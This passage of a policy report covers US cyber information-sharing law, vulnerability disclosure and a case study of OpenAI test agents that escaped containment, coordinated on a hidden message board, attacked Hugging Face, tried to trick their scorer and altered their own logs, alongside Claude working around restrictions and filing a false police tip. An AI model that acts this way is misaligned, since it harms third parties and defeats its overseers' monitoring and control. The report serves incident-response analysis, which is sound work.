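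Support for the Act in Congress looks broad, but Congress has not passed a long renewal. The temporary funding law of September passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to AAMC's *President Signs Continuing Resolution Extending FY26 Funding to December*. Those votes are weak evidence of support for the Act, though, because members were mainly voting to keep the government open.

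In 2025, Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds proposed a ten-year renewal without other changes, and the House Homeland Security Committee approved a ten-year bill with amendments. Morris's *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal* reports that by early 2026, committees had approved renewal bills but neither chamber had voted on one. The business groups were still asking for a long renewal in November.

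Defense One reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has routinely opposed clean extensions. He has wanted a renewal to bar CISA from any part in policing online speech. That concern is mostly about the agency's conduct, and Congress could address it in a separate law without leaving companies unsure whether they can report a stolen model.

The age of the definitions is a better reason to amend the Act. They do not explicitly mention AI or edge devices, such as home routers, that connect one network to another. The Congressional Research Service describes two ways to update them. Congress could add new kinds of attack and defence by name, or make the wording more general. A list that named prompts and poisoned data would reassure lawyers now, but might look dated within a few years. General wording would last longer, but might not reassure a cautious lawyer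 any more than the present text does.

Neither approach would automatically cover test results about a model's dangerous capabilities. Congress would have to decide whether to protect information about what a model can do, as well as about attacks and flaws. There is a good case for protecting it when a developer warns other developers or the government, but a broad clause could also let a company hide an embarrassing test result from regulators and the public. It would be safer to protect the warning itself while still letting regulators demand the underlying test records.

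Broader definitions also carry a privacy risk. If Congress made "AI interactions" a protected category, a provider could share whole conversations with little fear of being sued. An AI amendment should therefore keep the current requirement that information be *necessary* to describe a threat.

A sensible compromise would be to renew the Act for ten years and add a short clause confirming that its existing definitions apply to AI systems. That would settle most of the doubt about whether the Act covers injected prompts and poisoned data. Congress could then debate capability tests without another expiry date approaching. But members may lose interest in amending the law once it has been renewed for a decade.

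### Meeting in confidence: CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The Act protects indicators and defensive measures, but joint planning also involves candid talk about other things. A hospital group might admit that it has no fallback if its AI provider fails. The admission would help other members prepare, but it doesn't describe a threat.

US law generally requires groups of outsiders that advise federal agencies to meet in public and open their records. From 2006, companies and agencies could discuss weaknesses and draft plans in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS had exempted from those rules. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025, two months after CISA published the JCDC playbook.

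Companies could still email CISA about an attack, but their lawyers had a new reason to keep them out of joint planning meetings. The loss of legal protection mattered most for preparation, because companies preparing together have to discuss problems that no attacker has yet exploited.

ANCHOR-CI replaces CIPAC. Before speaking freely at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, a company should check whether the exemption from open-meeting rules covers that group and what happens to the notes. A private meeting does not give the company immunity from lawsuits. If ANCHOR-CI was created under the same legal authority as CIPAC, a future homeland security secretary could also end it without asking Congress.

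### The White House memo of December 2026

On 12 November 2026, members of the president's AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, Reuters reported. On 7 December the White House issued a memo telling regulators to review their policies at once and take lawful steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" with government and within industry (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

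Agencies have 12 months to do this work, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability companies can face for reporting, but companies must still fix the flaws they report and strengthen their defences. Stan also wrote that the Act's protections had lapsed in January, but Congress restored them four days later and has since extended them again.

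The memo could help with a problem the Act leaves open. A regulator could promise in advance that if a developer promptly and honestly reports that its own agent broke into another company, the report will count as a reason for leniency. A general statement that the agency welcomes reports would not change a lawyer's advice, so the promise would need to specify how quickly the developer must report and whether it still applies when the developer's own carelessness caused the incident.

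A White House memo cannot stop a customer or a victim from suing, and a federal agency's promise of leniency does not bind state prosecutors. Only Congress can extend the Act's immunity from lawsuits, and that immunity was due to expire four days after the White House issued the memo.

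## When a developer's own agents are the intruder: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not intended this and did not notice it. Hugging Face noticed within days but could not tell whose agents they were. The two companies connected their investigations a week after the intrusion ended.

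The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a research model for internal use. The research model's agents did most of the intruding.

### What each company knew, and when

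The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's first public statement (2026) with its later updates, and the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The details of Hugging Face's reconstruction and its correction come from Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

| Date | What the companies knew | Whom they told | What was still wrong or unknown |
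|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared message board and found forbidden internet access | No outsider that OpenAI mentions | How far this behaviour would spread |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff traced an alert to ExploitGym | No outsider that OpenAI mentions | Staff saw no need to stop the test |
| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of Artifactory, a program that supplied software to OpenAI's tests | JFrog, which makes Artifactory | The repair did not hold, and agents were online again by 8 July |
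| 16 July | Hugging Face had stopped an intrusion by an AI agent | Law enforcement and the public | Which model it was, and who ran it |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the intrusion | Hugging Face, which it contacted as a customer | OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI traced a new alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the test | No outsider that OpenAI mentions | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face |
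| 20 July | Credentials in OpenAI's evidence matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Who else the agents had affected |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | The public | OpenAI did not mention the earlier warnings or other victims |
| 27 July | Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions | The public | Its wording suggested that the agents had hacked the cloud company Modal |
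| 28–29 July | Agents had used four accounts at other services, and Modal's own systems were intact | The public, while OpenAI was still notifying the services | OpenAI did not name the services |
| 26 August | OpenAI had traced the warning signs back to the spring | The public | The prompt, and exactly why the agents attacked Hugging Face |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In May, agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. In an early note, an agent asked for a file it needed for its task. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment used six Hugging Face access tokens, which users had accidentally exposed online, and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. OpenAI does not say when it discovered the activity. If it knew before July, a routine message to Hugging Face would have given Hugging Face a reason to suspect OpenAI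 later.

The alert of 27 June was a better chance to act. Responders correctly linked unusual scanning in the research network to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They may have mistaken unauthorised behaviour for a normal part of the authorised test, since ExploitGym's tasks involve attacks.

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, saved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. But the managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the message board. OpenAI thought it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

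OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. No sharing scheme would have fixed this part of the failure, because OpenAI already had the information. One of its teams had seen the notes and the forbidden internet access about six weeks before the intrusion, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not act.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

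Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, found the intrusion, but the company had to guess who or what was behind it. On 20 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that Hugging Face had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop", although no humans had initiated it.

Hugging Face's clean-up was probably more expensive because it didn't know where the intrusion came from. The agents had left pieces of test code across its machines that looked to defenders like rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in a system. Tearing down whole groups of machines was often the safest option, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. OpenAI could have identified the test code, though Hugging Face might reasonably have rebuilt the machines anyway.

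On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's notice had already described an AI agent system that worked through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and seemed to be built on a tool for security research. That description should have prompted any company testing agents of this kind to check its own logs. OpenAI was running such a test, but it does not report checking its logs that day.

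Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Hugging Face told OpenAI this on 20 July, but neither company has said when Hugging Face's analysts first found the name. If the analysts had it by the 17th, a direct question could have settled the matter three days earlier.

The companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials while investigating an alert about its own network, and asked for them to be cancelled. It learned that it was responsible for the intrusion when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

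The alert came from a further compromise on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI could probably have prevented this by linking the cases on 17 July and stopping its tests. Without the alert, it might have taken longer to discover its role.

Press accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of its agent's role. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, a Fox Business article relaying a Reuters report, puts the discovery after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July but gives no exact day. OpenAI dates its evidence to 20 July. Forlini, also drawing on Reuters, reports that employees began to see signs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, which fits OpenAI's version.

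### Public accounts that changed

Hugging Face revised its account of how the agents got in. In its first notice, it said that two weaknesses in how it processed uploaded datasets had both let an attacker run code. According to the security firm Elastic, the reconstruction of 27 July showed that one weakness had exposed files and the other had allowed code to run. A company that had checked its own systems against the first notice would have needed to check them again. Even so, Hugging Face was right to publish early, because a rough description was more useful to others than a precise one eleven days later.

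OpenAI was slower to give details. In its statement of 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it gave no date for the discovery and did not mention the June alert or the July outage. On 28 July, it first named Artifactory as the program its agents had exploited. It described the earlier warnings in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, ten weeks after one of its teams had seen the forbidden internet access.

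The agents' motive is still in dispute. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagree after examining about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's request. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce an answer to any task and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers.

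METR and Redwood's explanation seems better supported, because it accounts for how much effort the agents put into disguising their methods. The explanation also matters to a victim, because Hugging Face would search for different stolen files if the agents wanted the scorer's code and not the solutions. But the two groups reviewed only the week of 7 to 13 July, so they could not test OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings.

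METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI's first statement had described a combination of models, which might have suggested a handful of programs. Responders need to know how many agents were involved to judge whether every one has stopped.

Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Hugging Face cannot independently confirm this. Delangue asked OpenAI to release redacted logs, according to Fortune (2026), but the August report did not include them and quoted only one short message, from May.

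Shortly after OpenAI's first statement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions the company had left open. By late August OpenAI had answered many of them, including how it found the activity and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. It still had not published the prompt it gave the agents or said how quickly it had notified each affected service.

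### Other people who needed a warning

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI listed four accounts that the agents had used on four services besides Hugging Face. The agents had relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read information in the other two. They had also used a few accounts during unrelated tests. OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners eight days after it had linked its agents to the intrusion.

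Modal rents out computers on which customers run their own programs. The agents broke into one customer's program and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief confirmed this to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face then changed its reconstruction to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Without that correction, Modal's other customers might have replaced their keys or moved their work unnecessarily.

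The case shows how long a chain of warnings can become. OpenAI can identify the service its agents used, but it may need that service's help to identify the customer. The customer may then have to warn its own users. The owners of the exposed access tokens are also victims, and some may be individuals with no security team. A developer that finishes its investigation before making the first call delays the warning to everyone further down the chain.

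OpenAI's August report still did not name the service that the agents used to store attack files. The omission may be justified, since OpenAI found no harm to that service beyond one user's account, but the name would have helped companies search their own records for traffic from the attack.

### When the government found out

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies but did not name them. According to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, the FBI knew of the intrusion before OpenAI noticed its agents' role. Several outlets carried the same claim, but all relied on Reuters and its unnamed sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. The FBI declined to comment. It probably learned of the intrusion by 16 July and almost certainly by 20 July, but neither date is official.

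Neither Hugging Face's first notice nor OpenAI's reports mention CISA or JCDC. Either company may have told them privately. According to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026), the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, so CISA could also have heard through the government. It is odd that OpenAI's 38-page account of the response does not mention reporting to CISA, since OpenAI helped write the JCDC playbook.

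OpenAI worked with many outsiders in its response, including Hugging Face, JFrog and experts retained by its lawyers, such as the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often run investigations through lawyers to keep the findings privileged, but this can make them slower to share those findings.

Other defenders learned much of what they knew from public posts. OT-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for operators of industrial systems, circulated a timeline that repeated the two companies' statements. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gathered corporate security chiefs and issued emergency guidance. These groups could warn their members quickly but could not tell them whose agents were involved until OpenAI announced it.

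### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with AI models from commercial providers. This required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It said the analysis took hours instead of days. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

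A provider cannot easily tell an investigator from an attacker when both submit the same code, so it has to establish who the user is beforehand. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders only after the two companies had connected their cases, and that access would have been more useful a week earlier. Providers could vet the security teams of likely victims in advance and give them a number to call if a model refuses urgent work.

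Hugging Face still had a good reason to use its own machines, because the attack records contained working credentials. If it had sent the records to an OpenAI model on 14 July, it would have given its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it. Smaller companies may be unable to run a capable model themselves. An ISAC could keep one ready for its members if it could protect the material they uploaded.

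### Later cases of late disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agency sites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

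In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other coverage.

The direct harm was much smaller than at Hugging Face, but the delay is more worrying in one respect. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help, whereas the police had little chance of recognising that a false tip came from a company's test. If a detective had taken it seriously, an innocent person might have come under suspicion. When a victim cannot recognise an agent's action, the developer's monitoring may be the only way to discover it.

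Reuters reports that developers disclosed other breakouts only after outsiders had found them. Together with the Hugging Face case, this is good evidence that developers do not reliably find such incidents first. It does not show how often developers miss them, because incidents that nobody notices are not counted.

Early disclosure also has drawbacks. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that finds a minor incident may decide it is safer to stay silent, particularly when existing state laws arguably do not require a report. But the subpoena came weeks after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for a serious intrusion, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a prompt report of a small one.

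### Trying the playbook on the case

The Hugging Face intrusion probably meets the JCDC playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, because the agents reached private datasets on a platform that stores and processes AI data. The definition does not require a human attacker. OpenAI had permission to run a test on its own machines, but this did not give its agents the right to enter Hugging Face's systems.

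The definition's phrase "without lawful authority" is much less helpful inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack test targets and given them access to Artifactory, so a responder on 27 June could have treated the scanning as part of a lawful test and concluded there was nothing to report. CISA could close this gap by stating that an agent acts without authority when it exceeds its operator's limits.

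The playbook probably does not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, just as it does not cover attacks on conventional software. A police tip form is not an AI system, and Claude did not create it. The victim's choice of software is a poor basis for deciding whether to tell other developers about such an event.

The reporting checklist assumes that a malicious attacker is targeting the AI system. The table shows how the two companies might have filled in some of the relevant items.

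| Information | Hugging Face on 16 July | What OpenAI could add later |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Unknown, and the item describes the victim's model, not the attacker's | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model |
| Lifecycle phase | Unknown | Internal evaluation |
| Attacker | An AI agent with an unknown operator | OpenAI's agents, acting without its intent |
| Affected systems | Internal machines, some datasets and credentials | Accounts at other services and a program on Modal |
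| Operator's instructions | No specific item | No specific item, and OpenAI has not published them |

A form for this kind of incident would record who operated the agent, what the operator had told it to do and whether every copy had stopped. The last item matters because OpenAI found and shut down another version from the research model's family on 29 July, a day after announcing that it had deactivated the prototype.

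CISA's exclusion of AI safety could also keep useful findings out of companies' reports. OpenAI discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task. Other developers would want to know this, since they may train their models in a similar way, but a company could treat it as a safety matter and leave it out of a report to CISA. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

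The playbook would have been most useful between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face could have sent CISA the server names and accounts from its logs, labeled so that CISA could share them with AI developers. CISA could then have asked each developer to search for them. OpenAI might have found a match within hours if Hugging Face had already extracted the right names and CISA had acted promptly.

### Whether ordinary notification would have been enough

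A sceptic could argue that the incident needed no AI playbook. Under ordinary practice, a company that finds an attack coming from its network tells the victim, the victim tells the police, and whoever finds a software flaw tells its maker. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw the day after it investigated the outage, and told Hugging Face about the agents the day it found the evidence. A routine request to cancel credentials was enough to connect the two investigations, without any special form.

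This argument is strong for the period after 20 July, when OpenAI knew it had a victim. The remaining weakness was that other services were notified slowly, and ordinary practice already calls for warning them promptly.

Before 20 July, ordinary notification could not work because OpenAI did not know there was anyone to notify, and Hugging Face did not know which company to ask. A body in contact with many developers could have asked all of them about the intrusion at once. That might have saved three or four days and ended the tests before the further compromise of 19 July, though it would not have prevented the original intrusion, which was over by 13 July.

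Better monitoring at OpenAI would have helped much more than faster sharing would have. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and not resumed it until they understood the message board, the intrusion might not have happened. In the Philadelphia case, too, the police could not have reported an incident they had not recognised.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut its test systems' access to the internet. On 25 July it stopped all work with the research model. It is now adding more barriers between its tests and the rest of its network and using its own models to look for weaknesses in them.

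OpenAI has extended the software that reads its models' written reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its most capable models. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software flagging a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The most important change for incident response is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step in stopping ExploitGym.

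This rule would probably have required the responders of 27 June to pause the test, if the alert counted as serious enough, because they had confirmed the activity and knew which test it came from. However, the rule depends on good monitoring, since the 30 minutes begin when the software flags a problem, not when an agent starts misbehaving.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment knowing what to look for. An outside group could run a harder test by secretly introducing a new kind of forbidden behaviour and timing the response.

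The investigation also found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved. Agents also became more likely to join the board as they had more time to work. OpenAI could therefore watch long attempts at unsolved tasks especially closely.

Hugging Face also closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing. Much of the intrusion had taken place over a weekend, and the company improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

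OpenAI is also writing a procedure for incidents in which a model acts outside its instructions. The procedure will list the behaviour that staff must escalate, the teams that must take part and the people who may stop a test or decide to warn affected companies. OpenAI has published a 30-minute target for alerting its own staff but no deadline for warning affected companies, and its plan does not mention notifying CISA or any other government agency.

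## Sharing flaws that AI models find

After OpenAI's agents took control of Artifactory, OpenAI privately told JFrog, the program's maker, about the flaw the agents had used. Security specialists call this practice *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, and its purpose is to let the maker fix a flaw before it becomes public. The practice developed when people found flaws a few at a time, but AI models now find them by the hundred. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a new clearinghouse to help deal with them.

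### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture can take over any program that uses a popular image library.

1. The researcher sends the library's maintainers a private report, with a picture that triggers the flaw.
2. The maintainers reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and work out which versions have it.
3. If other companies have built the library into their products, the maintainers or a neutral coordinator warn them too. In the US, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University often does this.
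4. Everyone who knows agrees to an embargo, a period of silence in which the maintainers write and test a fix.
5. On an agreed day, the maintainers release the fix with a public notice and usually a CVE number.
6. Users install the fix.

If the maintainers ignore the report, the researcher may publish the flaw after a deadline, often 90 days, which gives slow maintainers a reason to act.

The public release of a fix also lets attackers compare the old code with the new to find what changed, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

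Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, co-wrote the two international standards for handling reported flaws. One covers dealings with the finder and the public, and the other covers investigation and repair inside the company. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she criticises new guidance from CISA, the NSA and three foreign agencies for leaving out the standard on repair. A company that accepts reports but has no process for fixing flaws will only build up a list of them.

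### What changes when models find flaws in bulk

Microsoft's monthly security update for July 2026 covered 622 vulnerabilities, plus another 427 in Chromium, the code that its Edge browser is built on. Ullrich (2026) blamed AI in the headline of *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, but the totals alone don't show how many of the flaws a model found.

Microsoft can pay people to deal with such numbers, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. A volunteer with five hours a week might need an hour to check each report. If ten research teams run similar models on the project and each reports the same four flaws in different words, the volunteer receives 40 reports and could need eight weeks to establish that they describe only four flaws.

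Even correct reports can pile up. Moussouris writes that makers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, or about 6%. She also gives a count of 27 fixes, unchanged since 22 May, and doesn't explain the difference, so the share is uncertain. But either count supports her point that bugs are being found faster than they are fixed.

Experts disagree about how much work checking reports still takes. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, says the worry about this work is "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris says people still do most of the checking. Both could be right if the share of false reports has fallen while the number of true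 ones has grown.

Defenders also have less time. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can use AI to write a working attack on a newly disclosed flaw within minutes. In March, the security firm Mandiant said patches arrived an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop. A long embargo is riskier too, because a second team with a similar model may find the same flaw before the embargo ends.

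In September, CISA ended its weekly round-ups of new vulnerabilities to focus on helping companies decide which ones matter, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026).

### The clearinghouse in the June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

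The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks.

| Task | What it could mean in practice | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate scanning for flaws and prevent clashes | Members divide up the software so that they don't all search the same program | Researchers who are not members will scan what they like |
| Discover and validate flaws | Analysts confirm that a flaw is real and merge duplicate reports | Somebody has to pay for enough analysts |
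| Coordinate and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches | Engineers help to fix the most dangerous flaws first and get the patches to users | A hospital and a bank may need to patch in a different order |

Moussouris raised most of the difficulties in the table. She thinks that members may save some computing time by dividing up their searches, but that each organisation will still have to set its own priorities. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive were most hopeful about the third task. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and could tell a water utility which flaw to fix first or how to protect a machine it cannot patch.

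The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. These arrive through VINCE, an online platform where finders, makers and coordinators discuss a flaw privately. Officials said a team of industry and government engineers would then rank and fix the flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos would help look for more. They were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

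On 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as a software capability for taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies that Gold Eagle does not replace their existing disclosure programmes and that they should report an attack in progress through the usual incident channels.

Moussouris warned in August that CERT/CC, which was to handle the reports, had too few analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. A month later CISA replaced VINCE with a new version, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that VINCE-NT has clearer forms and automates part of publishing notices. That may save some time, but CISA is short of staff too.

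The government did not name the participating companies at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would join, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Industry had already started similar programmes. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to fix. Moussouris recommended measuring repair times before and after the programme started. Without both measurements, even a large number of fixes would not show whether Gold Eagle had made any difference.

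### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), its developers prepared emergency fixes for two critical flaws in October 2026. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. They affected versions going back to 5.4.0, released in 2012.

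The developers placed the details under embargo until 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the details leaked early. The table combines OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) with the dated statements that Tsai collected in *PHP2Shell* (2026). Several of the sightings come from honeypots, decoy servers that security teams set up to attract attackers.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody using an anonymising network tries the attack on an Amazon honeypot |
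| 20 October, 21:57 | A request shaped like the attack reaches an OffSeq honeypot |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon records more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The PHP developers release the fixes |
| 25 October | The security firm Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable honeypots |

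Amazon could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone under the embargo may have leaked it, or someone else with a capable model may have found it independently. The difference matters for future embargoes because stricter secrecy would prevent only leaks.

When rumours of the leak circulated on the 21st, website owners knew that a dangerous flaw existed and when the fix would arrive, but had no official way to protect themselves before then. Independent developers suggested switching off certain upload features. Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, replied that the only remedy was to upgrade. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

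After the fixes were released, hosting companies could protect many customers at once. DreamHost said it had updated its entire network. Older sites were harder to protect. OffSeq lists ready-made fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and source code that a specialist could adapt for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but nothing for earlier versions.

No mass attack had followed by late October, and Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. The known damage was limited, but Dream's 25 servers included systems in an environment affiliated with the US government, and the attackers had combined the PHP flaws with another flaw to gain full control. According to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, one reason there were not more victims is that the attack needs successive requests to reach the same slot on a server, which is easy on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website.

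Bagley's explanation is more convincing than the idea that quick patching prevented a disaster, because many old sites probably stayed unpatched and nobody reported a wave of break-ins among them. But site owners could not have known this on 21 October, and attackers already seemed to have the method, so taking sites offline for a few hours was reasonable.

The accounts that Tsai collected do not mention Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse was meant to help protect widely used open-source software like this, so the government should explain whether Gold Eagle took part and, if so, whom it warned.

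### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

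Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency saw no immediate threat.

PHP's developers could fix its flaws in one place and release the update, but no single company can do that for a weak encryption algorithm, because banks, phone makers and governments have all built it into their own products. Replacing the algorithm can take years, and doing so doesn't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already copied and may later learn to read.

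Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to withhold the method. A bank can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing how the old algorithm fails, so secrecy does it little harm. It has more reason to want the algorithm's name, since it may have hundreds of systems and no way to tell which to replace first. But anyone with a strong model could use the name to look for the weakness. Two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, so others may soon do the same.

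Withholding the name of the affected algorithm also leads people to guess. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price after the announcement. The Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). That would reassure banks, but it also gives attackers one fewer algorithm to try. The companies will probably struggle to keep the name secret for long if people keep asking which systems are safe.

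### Telling a few people or warning everyone

The case for telling a small group first is that only some people can act on the details. PHP's developers can write a fix, and a large hosting company can install it for thousands of customers. A village clinic with an old website can do neither, and sending it the full report would create one more place from which the report could leak.

But the clinic could still use a warning without the details. It could take the site offline for an afternoon, or ask its supplier to have someone ready when the fix comes out. PHP's developers made this possible by giving a release time in advance. It seems best to give the technical details to those who can make or distribute the fix, and to tell everyone else the product's name, how serious the flaw is and when to expect the fix. Even that can help attackers, so the public warning should come shortly before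 the fix unless the flaw has already leaked.

Early access can also favour large companies, whose customers are protected while a smaller rival's are not. The June order partly addresses this by telling CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. But a tool is of limited use to a utility with nobody to run it, and the order does not promise these organisations early warning of a flaw. Gold Eagle could publish its membership rules so that smaller companies know how to join, or at least which of their suppliers belong.

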